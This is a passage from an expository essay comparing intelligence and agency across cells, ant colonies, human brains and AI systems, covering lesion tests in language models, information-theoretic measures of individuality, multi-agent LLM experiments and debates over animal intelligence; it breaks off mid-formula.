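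Training can encourage specialisation more directly. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a method that makes groups of neurons compete for inputs by rewarding the network for using only a few groups on each input and different groups on different inputs. The groups came to respond to particular classes of input, with almost no loss of accuracy. Forcing the connections into clusters, by contrast, reduced accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles.

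### The removal test

To find out what a part contributes, an investigator can disable it and see which abilities fail. A careful version of the test has four steps:

1. Use one set of data to choose the part, for example by finding the units that respond most strongly to sentences.
2. Disable it, and use new data to test many abilities, including some that it shouldn't affect.
3. Disable the same number of randomly chosen units.
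4. Disable a different part, chosen for a different ability, and repeat all the tests.

Here are invented results for a language model:

| Units disabled | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% |
| Part A | 60% | 88% |
| Random units | 93% | 88% |
| Part B | 93% | 55% |

Without the last row, we couldn't conclude that part A is specialised for grammar. The random units rule out the number of units as the explanation, but part A may do something that every task needs, and the grammar test may be more sensitive to its loss. A tired person may fail a chess problem but still tie their shoes, which doesn't show that tiredness affects a part of the brain reserved for chess. The results for part B are harder to explain this way, because grammar survived when arithmetic failed. Psychologists call this pair of opposite results a double dissociation.

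H.M.'s surgery left him almost unable to form new memories of facts and events but still able to improve at mirror drawing. On its own, this could mean that mirror drawing relies less on memory. But researchers later found roughly the opposite pattern in some people with Huntington's disease, who were slow to learn new skills but recognised recently seen words fairly well. Together, the two patterns are much better evidence that the brain handles these kinds of learning differently.

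Even a clear loss of function after damage doesn't reveal what the damaged part normally does. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that removing a resistor may make a radio howl, although the resistor isn't there to suppress howling. Béna and Goodman also caution that experiments that damage one site at a time, including double dissociations, can mislead. If two parts are redundant, for instance, an investigator may have to disable both to find out what they do.

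### Specialised parts in language models

In 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the test to 18 language models. They borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas and looked for units that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Disabling these units badly damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while disabling random units didn't.

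*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that this doesn't establish a language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled units by setting their activity to zero. If a unit is normally very active, setting it to zero can put the rest of the network into a state that never occurred in training, and almost any ability might then fail. Random units are a weak control for this, because few of them are likely to be so active. Setting each unit to its average activity instead removes its response to the particular input and disrupts the rest of the network less.

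Other experiments have found similar differences between selected and random units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), disabling the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon reduced performance by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a larger effect from disabling 5,228 of a model's 458,752 neurons. The model's next word changed grammatical category 41% of the time, compared with about 4% for random neurons. But this measure counts every change of category, even when the new word is just as grammatical. For example, both "old" and "man" can follow "the".

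None of these comparisons with random units is a double dissociation. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) comes closer, because it compares damage to weights that matter for several languages with damage to weights that matter mainly for one. Zeroing the most important 1% of the shared weights made the model much worse at predicting text. Zeroing weights for a single language had more selective effects. We should expect the model to get worse at that language, since the weights were selected for their importance to it. The better evidence of specialisation is that the model's predictions in the other languages worsened less.

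The removal test can also underestimate what a unit does. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes words like "the" and "of" from words like "dog". Disabling it hardly changed the model's predictions, because training had spread the same information over many units. The paper recommends removing the shared pattern of activity from all of them at once. Networks may also compensate for damage. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) gives this explanation for why disabling random units in its experiments reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

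### Does modularity help a system learn?

If different skills depend on different parts of a network, learning a new skill needn't disturb the old ones. In 2015 Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune tested this idea with simulated animals that had to learn which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous. The foods in summer differed from those in winter, so an animal had to learn about one set without forgetting the other. Networks that had evolved with a penalty on connections were more modular, learned new foods faster and forgot less about the old ones than networks that had evolved without it. The penalty also tends to leave networks with fewer connections, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of modularity.

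Engineers can separate skills by design. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes agents that keep several policies and choose or weight them according to the situation. This helps the agents adapt without forgetting what they learned.

Brains may benefit from modules that change. In 2011 Danielle Bassett and colleagues scanned the brains of people practising sequences of finger movements over several sessions. They grouped brain regions whose activity rose and fell together, using a version of *Q* that follows groups over time. They calculated each person's flexibility, meaning how often regions moved between groups. A region that changed groups at 6 of 24 opportunities, for example, would have a flexibility of 0.25. People with greater flexibility in one session tended to learn more in the next.

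Flexibility in one session predicted learning in a later one, so the later learning can't have caused the flexibility. But something else, such as alertness or motivation, could have raised both. The groups were also based on shared activity, not physical connections, so the result doesn't show that the brain's physical connections changed.

Zack Dulberg and colleagues studied separate needs instead of separate skills in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Their simulated agent had to keep several internal quantities, comparable to hunger and thirst, near their ideal levels. They compared a single network that learned to maximise one overall value with a set of modules, one for each need, that competed to control the agent. The modular agent was much better at keeping the quantities near those levels, and its design also helped it explore and adapt when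 the world changed.

A simple example shows how modules might help. Suppose a food module rates going left at 5 and right at 1, while a water module rates them at 0 and 3. If the agent adds the ratings, it goes left, by 5 to 4. As it gets thirstier, the water module's ratings might rise to 0 and 6, and the agent would go right, by 7 to 5. Its changing needs therefore lead it to visit different places, even if nobody has programmed it to explore. If the water moves, only the water module has to relearn where to go, whereas a single network would have to revise a value that mixes both needs.

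Dulberg and colleagues divided the modular agent to match its needs, so their experiment shows that suitable modules help but not how a learner could discover them. The "selves" in their title are also open to interpretation, because the modular agent's better results don't show whether each module is an agent in its own right.

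## Deciding whether a system is one agent or many

It can be hard to tell whether a system is one agent or many, as with Dulberg's agent, whose modules might be agents themselves. An ant colony can choose a new nest and move into it without any ant directing the move. A company can run ten copies of one language model on a single programming job, with one copy planning, eight writing code and one checking it. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues studied people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When a picture reached only the right half, these patients would typically say they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the matching object by touch with their left hand.

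The number of agents we find in each case depends on what we count. Bodies and running processes are the easiest to count. The colony has hundreds of bodies, the programming system has ten processes, and the patient has one body with two hemispheres that exchange little information.

To count sets of goals, an investigator needs a situation in which the parts' goals would differ. Honeybee workers usually act for the good of the hive, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. Other workers eat most of these eggs. Watching the bees gather nectar would not reveal this conflict. In the programming system, the company might reward the writers for every piece of code the checker accepts and instruct the checker to reject faulty code. The copies would then have partly opposed goals even though their weights are identical.

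We can also ask at which level behaviour is easiest to predict, and apply measures of goal-directedness to both the parts and the whole. Knowing how many ants have gathered in the new nest helps us predict when a colony will move, but knowing what one ant has just touched helps more in predicting where that ant will walk in the next ten seconds.

These counts can differ even within one person. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two split-brain patients could say, or show with either hand, whether something had appeared anywhere in their field of view and where it was. But they couldn't compare two things shown on opposite sides. Each patient seemed to have two separate systems for comparing pictures, but answered the questions as one person.

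### Does the whole predict more than its parts?

One way to make the question of levels precise is to ask whether the whole predicts what happens next better than its parts do separately. Suppose two members of a group each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the outcome is whether their choices differ. Beforehand, the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning either member's choice alone leaves the odds even, so it provides 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information about the outcome. Learning both choices reveals the outcome, so it provides 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

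*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) gives this rule, known in logic as XOR, as a standard example of an outcome that neither source predicts alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) uses the term "synergistic" for information that sources provide only in combination. It distinguishes this from redundant information, which several sources each provide, and unique information, which only one source provides.

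A simple score is the information from all the parts together minus the sum of what each provides alone:

| Case | First alone | Second alone | Both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random choices; the outcome is whether they differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two members always choose alike; the outcome is their choice | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Two people each turn a key half the time; a lock opens only if both do | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

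The lock gets a positive score although it has no goals, so the test detects integration rather than agency. A negative score is also easy to misread. If ten soldiers march in perfect step, each one's movements give the same bit of information about where the squad will go, and the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Yet we could predict the squad very well by treating it as one unit. Riedl and Rosas note that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information, which seriously limits the test for AI systems made of copies.

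To separate the kinds of information, an investigator also has to choose a definition of redundancy. She needs one because, with two members, she can measure three quantities (what each member predicts and what both predict together) but wants to know four (what is unique to each, what is redundant and what is synergistic). Researchers have proposed several definitions, and some of the requirements behind them are incompatible. With six or more members, the full calculation is impractical under any definition.

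### Finding the boundary of an individual

The two members in the example have no history, whereas an agent persists. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, therefore define individuals as collections of parts that carry information from their past into their future. If *S* is the present state of a candidate system, *S*′ its next state and *E* the present state of its surroundings, their main measures are

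organismal individuality = *I*(*S*′; *S*)

colonial individuality = *I*(*S*′; *S* | *E*)

environmental determination = *I*(*S*′; *E* | *S*)

The organismal measure is how much the system's present state reveals about its next state. The colonial measure is how much it reveals to someone who already knows the state of the surroundings. Environmental determination is how much the surroundings reveal to someone who already knows the state of the system. Here are the values in bits for some simple systems with two equally likely states:

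| System | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch that stays as someone left it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A weather vane in a wind that keeps changing at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A weather vane in a wind that never changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A system whose next state depends on whether it now differs from its random surroundings | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In a steady wind, a weather vane appears to determine its own future direction, because the wind that set its direction yesterday is still blowing today. An investigator who used only the organismal measure would mistake the persistence of the weather for a property of the vane. The names of the measures matter less than the formulas, since the 2014 version associated what is now the colonial measure with single organisms and used a different one for colonies.

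Choosing the boundary is harder than calculating the measures. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide *n* variables into a system and its surroundings, which is more than a million for 20 variables. Krakauer and colleagues suggest enlarging the system until prediction stops improving. But they acknowledge that their two measures of individuality never fall as the system grows, so finding an exact boundary requires a penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to model ecosystems with a stricter rule. An individual must predict its own future better than any of its parts, and adding anything to it must make the prediction worse.

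Some systems may have no obvious boundary. Solé and colleagues give the example of xenobots, small moving constructs that researchers build from living cells. Experimenters and design software shape what xenobots become, so it is unclear where the organism ends.

The answer can also change over time. *Community First Theory* applied similar measures to *Tetrahymena*, another single-celled pond organism, as the cells divided. Early on, 97% of cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. By the middle of the experiment, when there were eight cells, 27% had futures that depended almost entirely on their own state. Some of the coupling returned shortly before the next division.

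Observation alone cannot distinguish exact copies. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Under one rule, a square pattern splits into four individuals. Two exact copies have the same content, so measuring that content cannot tell them apart. An investigator can instead alter one and check whether the other's future changes. Doubrovinski also proves that two systems can behave identically when left alone but contain different individuals.

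The same procedure would work for copies of a language model. If two copies receive the same input and choose their words without randomness, they will write the same text. To find out whether they are separate processes, we could change a word in one copy's input and see whether the other's output changes. If both copies write to a shared file of notes, the change may spread, and the two will be less separate.

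### Ten language models guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied the information test to groups of ten agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

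Identical agents do badly at this game. If the target is 230 and all ten agents guess 20, the total is 200, which is too low. If they all then guess 25, the total is 250, which is too high, and the group may go back and forth indefinitely. The group would succeed if three agents moved to 30 and the other seven stayed at 20.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received an invented personality with a name, job and values. In the third, agents received personalities and an instruction to think about what the others might do. He measured how well each group's error in one round predicted its error in the next, then subtracted what each agent's guess predicted separately. He compared the result with results from shuffled data, in which any real coordination would have disappeared.

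Only about 3.5% of groups passed this test individually at the usual 5% threshold, fewer than we would expect by chance if there were no synergy. But when Riedl combined all the groups' results, the evidence for synergy was very strong, presumably because many groups each showed weak evidence of it. A separate analysis that corrected for bias also gave a typical score above zero in every condition. The experiment therefore supports a claim about such groups on average, but the test could not reliably show whether a particular group was integrated.

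When agents were instructed to think about others, the guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error, which they typically didn't in the other conditions. Agents also settled into more distinct roles. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a mere collection of agents into an integrated collective. However, the three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, and the groups given this instruction didn't succeed significantly more often. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups with more of both did better.

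The agents influenced one another only through a program that added up their guesses, so that program is part of what made the group a unit, much as the lock connects two people with keys. Riedl cautions that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition. He also didn't test whether a group does better than one agent. That would be hard to test with this game, because one agent that knew it was alone could keep halving the range.

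### Groups that do better than their members

Psychologists have looked for a different sign of unity by testing whether a group has an intelligence of its own. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported on 699 people who worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor, similar to the general factor in individuals' test scores, accounted for about 43% of the variation. This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15), and more strongly with their average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26).

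A 2021 meta-analysis by Riedl, Woolley and colleagues, covering 22 studies and 1,356 groups, again found a general factor and concluded that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill. Woolley's team produced much of this research, and independent studies have been less favourable. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in three studies and reported in 2017 that members' own intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. In the same year Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson argued that the published data gave little support to a general factor. They suggested that some groups may have made little effort on any task, which would make scores on unrelated tasks rise and fall together.

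Even an undisputed factor would show only that some groups are consistently better than others. To find out what working together adds, we need to compare a group with the same number of people working separately. Suppose four people working separately each have an independent 40% chance of solving a puzzle. The chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. A group of four that solves 80% of such puzzles does twice as well as a typical member working alone, but worse than four people who work separately and submit their best answer.

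To compare individuals with groups, Tabea Dreyer and colleagues (2025) had longhorn crazy ants and people move a T-shaped load through two narrow gaps, in mazes scaled to their size. The ants worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. The people worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26. Some human groups had to work without speaking or gesturing, and wore masks and sunglasses to hide their expressions.

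People did better than ants on average, because they could work out the shape of the problem. But larger groups of ants were more efficient than smaller ones, while larger groups of people were less efficient. Groups of people who couldn't communicate tended to pull in the most obvious direction, as the ants did, and they did worse. In a large group of ants, the shared direction of pulling persisted after the load hit a wall, so the load tended to slide along the wall until it reached an opening. This persistence works as a short-term memory in the group's motion, which a single ant doesn't have.

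This is better evidence for treating the ants as a unit than a high score alone, because the experiment identifies something that exists only at the group level and helps predict what the load will do. The ability is still narrow, and a colony that is good at moving loads may be no better than its members at anything else.

### Where an ant colony stores what it learns

A colony can also improve with practice. The rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* lives in small crevices, and when its nest is damaged, scouts search for another. They lead nestmates to a promising site one at a time, and once enough ants have gathered there, the scouts switch to carrying the rest of the colony, which is much quicker. In 2004 Langridge, Franks and Sendova-Franks reported that colonies that had to move repeatedly completed later moves faster.

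By De Houwer's definition, the colony has learned if the repeated moves caused the improvement, but that doesn't mean it has a memory separate from its members. The researchers later tracked individual ants and found that workers with experience of earlier moves contributed to the improvement, so at least part of the memory was in individual ants.

The colony can still speed up even if no ant carries faster. Suppose 100 ants need carrying and each round trip takes two minutes. Ten carriers will finish in 20 minutes. If experience leads ten more workers to start carrying right away, the colony will finish in ten minutes. Experience has changed how many ants carry and when they start, much as a betting market can learn through a change in who holds the money.

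An experimenter could locate the memory by testing each place it might be. If a trained colony loses its improvement when she removes the experienced carriers, the improvement depended on those ants. If the colony loses it when she moves them all to a clean arena, the improvement depended partly on scent marks or familiar landmarks. If experienced carriers from several colonies perform no better when she puts them together, the improvement probably depended on how they had divided the work in their original colonies.

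### AI systems that are not single agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued against the common assumption that advanced AI will be one agent with one set of goals. He pointed out that AI development consists of tasks such as gathering data, designing models and testing them. If companies automate these tasks one by one, AI can accelerate its own development even if no single system has the goal of improving itself. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. Each service would have a limited task and limited resources. A translation service, for example, would translate a book and then stop. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, including developing new services.

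An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act, but different systems can supply each of these. When a driver follows a satnav, the driver chooses the destination and steers, while the satnav supplies the map and the route. An executor carrying out a will pursues goals set by someone who has died. Similarly, a language model in a harness can pursue a written goal that a user can replace without changing the model's weights.

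An investigator can examine such a system by replacing one part at a time. If a new written goal completely changes what the system pursues, the old goal was in the text. If the system keeps drifting towards the same end whatever goal it is given, the planning part probably has a bias or goal of its own. For example, a satnav whose maker is paid by a chain of petrol stations might give good directions to every destination but still choose routes that pass unusually many of the chain's stations.

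The main argument against Drexler's picture is that competition favours agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that a system that only advises people has to wait for them to act, so companies will gain by letting it act for itself. An agent can also choose which experiments to run and which data to learn from, which should make it more intelligent as well as faster. Keeping everything in one agent also avoids having to pass information between separate parts, where some of it would be lost or take too long to convey.

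These arguments seem strong against systems that need human approval at every step, but they are weaker against systems of many parts that act without approval. A company's departments lose information when they write to each other, yet large companies still divide work among many people. AI may differ, since one model can have many more skills than one employee, but researchers can measure whether a single agent does better than a team.

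In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four ways of organising a team. They tested 180 configurations, using models from three companies and four sets of tasks. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts of a question, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the previous ones, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%.

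The teams and the single agents had similar amounts of computing power, so whatever a team used for messages was unavailable for the task. Teams also tended to help little or do harm when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold comes from 2025 models and may not hold for later ones. Whether a team does better than a single agent will probably still depend on the task, because dividing the work helps only if the work can be divided.

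If many copies of one model act together and cause harm, the outcome alone doesn't show whether each copy was pursuing its own goal or the group was acting as one agent. Performance is therefore not enough to decide how many agents to hold responsible.

### Debates inside one model

Some researchers see several participants even in a single model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these models reason better because they simulate a debate among different perspectives. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models on 8,262 problems, and used another language model to judge the models' text.

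Researchers found that DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask itself questions and answer them, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the text. In one chemistry problem, the judge identified five perspectives, including a sceptical one that rechecked assumptions.

To test whether conversation helps, the team identified a pattern of activity in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that was associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!" Strengthening this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles similar to the Game of 24 raised its accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Steering the model in the opposite direction lowered its accuracy to 23.8%.

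This is good evidence that the pattern affects reasoning, but weaker evidence that debate affects it. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern helped only about four percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. The surprise pattern also made the model check its work and backtrack more, and one person can be surprised by a result and recheck it without debating anyone.

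The count of perspectives depends on the judge. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how many the judge would find in the notes of one person who keeps changing her mind.

The perspectives also lack most of what would make them separate agents. They share one set of weights, training rewarded them all for the same correct answer, and each can read everything the others have written, so none has private information. It seems more accurate to say that a single agent is using a method of reasoning that people often use in groups.

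Text that reads like a debate may not reflect a real one, either. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) studied the point in a chain of thought at which a model has settled on its answer. "Wait" and "but" were among the most common signs of reconsideration both before and after that point, so a model can continue to write objections that no longer affect the answer. To test whether an objection matters, an investigator could delete or reverse it, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.

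## Comparing unlike systems and drawing conclusions about minds

An investigator could test a cell, an ant colony and an AI agent for every property discussed so far and still be unable to compare them. A test can be easy for one system and impossible for another for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a box-opening task that tests how well primates understand physical objects. The task requires skilful hands, so a dolphin could fail it even if it understood the objects.

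With language models, the usual danger is that a test is too easy because the model has already seen the answers. If a model memorised the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions from its training data and guessed on the other 60, it would get about 15 of those right and score about 55% without being able to work out any of the answers. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 new arithmetic problems to match a public set that many models had probably seen. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models scored nearly the same on both sets.

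An investigator can change a task so that it tests the same ability without penalising an animal for its body or rewarding a model for memorised answers. A dolphin could push a lever with its snout instead of opening a box, and a model could answer new questions. But the new task may also be harder or easier than the old one. If people who have seen neither set of questions do equally well on both, but a model scores lower on the new set, it had probably memorised answers to the old one. It is harder to check that a lever is as difficult for a dolphin as a box is for a chimpanzee, because no animal can try both tasks with both bodies.

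The systems also differ in pace and stamina. In the 45 seconds that *Stentor* takes to stretch out after contracting, a program could answer thousands of questions. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task without getting tired. The algorithm also has only the skills it gained in training, whereas a driver looking out for pedestrians can't set aside everything else she knows about streets.

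### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) recommends distinguishing what a system knows (its competence) from what it does when tested (its performance), as developmental psychologists already do. For example, an English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the right word.

Babies apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, even though they drop their toys as if they didn't know this. When researchers showed them objects that seemed to float in mid-air, they stared longer than at objects resting on a surface. Allowing for a limitation can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of human speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes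 it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, although Nim was only one animal.

Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and image-recognition networks fairer:

- **Give the machine a human limitation.** Changes too small for people to see can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made networks view pictures through a model of the human eye, fooling them took larger changes, and people who glimpsed the altered cat also tended to see a dog.
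- **Give people a machine's limitation.** Some networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the network's own labels, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each a suitable version of the task.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

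One difference seemed to survive all three tests. Nine networks scored at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. These networks pass information in one direction only, without feedback, and Firestone took their failure as a sign that they differ deeply from human vision. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, concluded that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback after all. A difference can therefore survive several fair tests and still depend on how engineers built or trained particular networks.

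*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. For example, a model usually receives text in chunks of several letters, so it may miscount the letters in a word even if it can count. If it counts correctly when an investigator puts spaces between the letters, its earlier mistake came from how it received the word.

The distinction can also become an excuse, since an investigator could blame any failure on some obstacle. An investigator who does this should name the obstacle and show that removing it improves the result.

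### Macphail's null hypothesis

In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, Macphail (1987) applied this caution to comparisons between animal species. He argued that experiments had failed to show any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, so researchers should assume, until someone proves otherwise, that a goldfish is as intelligent as a chimpanzee. He thought that humans are more intelligent because only they have an inborn capacity to acquire language.

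His main argument was that perception, motivation or physical ability could explain every failure. We can't make a rat and a goldfish equally hungry, because it makes no sense to compare their levels of hunger. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had proposed a way around this problem, which he called systematic variation. Instead of trying to make two species equally hungry, the experimenter tests each at many levels of hunger. Here are invented results for a task in which guessing gives 50%:

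| Time without food | Species A | Species B, result 1 | Species B, result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 85% | 52% | 55% |
| 24 hours | 85% | 49% | 80% |
| 36 hours | 80% | 51% | 60% |

In result 1, hunger doesn't explain why species B fails. In result 2, species B can do the task, but an experimenter who tested it only after 12 hours without food would probably have missed this. To refute Macphail's hypothesis, a researcher would have to find a species that fails under every reasonable condition at a task another species can do. Testing just five levels each of hunger, brightness, reward size and time between trials takes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and Macphail acknowledged that researchers had rarely used this method.

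Experiments with goldfish show why a single failure isn't enough to conclude that a species lacks an ability. Rats that had been running for 256 food pellets slowed down when the reward fell to 16, and became slower than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish that had been swimming for 40 worms did not slow down when the reward fell to 4. Bitterman concluded that the rats had expected more, and that goldfish can't form expectations. He later found that goldfish do learn to associate one stimulus with another, which was what he had meant by an expectation. Whether rats become slower than the comparison group also depends on the kind of reward, the rats' age and what the experimenter measures.

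Critics objected to the burden of proof. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, argued that demanding consistent reports of failure was unfair because researchers have trouble publishing negative results. This difficulty helps explain why such reports were missing, but it isn't evidence that the failures occurred.

A later review, *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, uses studies of birds to argue that intelligence does vary between species. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) supports Macphail's claim that species do not differ in kind of intelligence, but not his claim that they do not differ in degree. It suggests that species differ mainly in how carefully experimenters must allow for such conditions. On this view, species B in result 2 of the invented example would be less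 intelligent than species A because it succeeds under fewer conditions. This fits the broad definition of intelligence, although a species could also succeed under fewer conditions because it is fussy about food.

Macphail's hypothesis seems more useful as a rule for interpreting experiments than as a description of animals. Failing to find a difference is good evidence of equality only if the tests could have found one. His exception for humans also has to meet his own standard, which is to rule out other explanations before attributing a difference in performance to intelligence. Teaching the chimpanzee Nim to sign ruled out his inability to speak as the explanation for his failure to learn a language, but he might still have cared less about grammar than a child does.

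### Simple explanations and idealised people

Morgan's canon, a rule older than Macphail's caution about failures, applies to successes. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan wrote that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. He had watched his dog Tony learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony discovered the trick by accident and slowly perfected it. Someone who saw only the finished trick might think Tony understood how the latch worked, but under the canon they should prefer trial and error as the explanation.

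Under Morgan's canon, we shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. This guards against reading human thoughts into animals, but it requires us to know which faculties are lower, and it doesn't make the simpler explanation true. Morgan later added that we may use a higher faculty to explain behaviour if we have independent evidence that the animal has it.

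The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns of the opposite mistake, scoring an animal or a machine against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. He calls this anthropofabulation. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine the performance of AI systems sceptically but rarely ask how the human comparison was chosen and scored.

If a language model invents a reason for its answer, we shouldn't contrast it with an imaginary person who always knows her own reasons. People can be wrong about their reasons too. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position.

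Buckner's warning is compatible with Morgan's canon if we apply the canon to people as well. An investigator could give people and models the same questions, mix up the answers, and have them scored by someone who doesn't know which answers came from people.

### One score or a profile

A fair test of one ability leaves open whether we can combine many abilities into a single score. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views that often go unstated. Realists hold that intelligence is a single universal process that science can discover, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to an environment and a history, and that ranking unlike systems is impossible or meaningless.

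Realists and pluralists would interpret the desert ant's navigation differently. The ant tracks distance and direction, a method that works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a route under uncertainty, in different ways. A pluralist would answer that this shared problem exists only in the observer's description. That answer seems too strong, because whether an ant gets home or dies in the sand doesn't depend on how we describe it.

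Combining the results into one score is harder to justify, because the ranking can depend on how each environment is weighted. Suppose a desert ant gets home 90% of the time on open ground and 20% of the time in a forest, while a wood ant manages 40% and 80%. If both places count equally, the wood ant scores higher, by 60% to 55%. If open ground counts for 70% of the score, the desert ant scores higher, by 69% to 52%. Legg and Hutter's universal measure also needs such weights. A profile that lists both results avoids choosing weights, and still lets us rank the ants if one does better in both places.

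Evidence from animals mostly favours comparing species by a profile of abilities rather than a single score. Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, reports that whether a species has one cognitive ability is a poor guide to whether it has others. Reed warblers can distinguish cuckoo eggs from their own by very slight differences, yet they feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their young. A single score may still make sense within a species, as it did for Matzel's mice.

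Researchers also have to choose which abilities to compare. Abbas and colleagues note that researchers tend to value abilities that people are good at, such as causal reasoning, over smell or spatial memory.

Pluralism has its own difficulty. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also treat the two views as ends of a range, so a researcher can look for common principles without expecting a single ranking.

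Solé and colleagues propose such an intermediate approach with "cognition spaces", three-dimensional plots on which they place systems and look for clusters and empty regions. For animals with nervous systems and for machines, the dimensions are agency, the complexity of interactions between agents, and the complexity of computation. Ant colonies combine simple individuals with dense interactions, while honeybee colonies have more individual learning and memory. Artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency. This leaves a large gap, which the researchers hope hybrids of living and artificial parts might fill.

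The gap depends partly on how they define agency, which is the capacity of a system to keep itself in existence through its own actions. Their formula is

agency = |∂*J* / ∂π|

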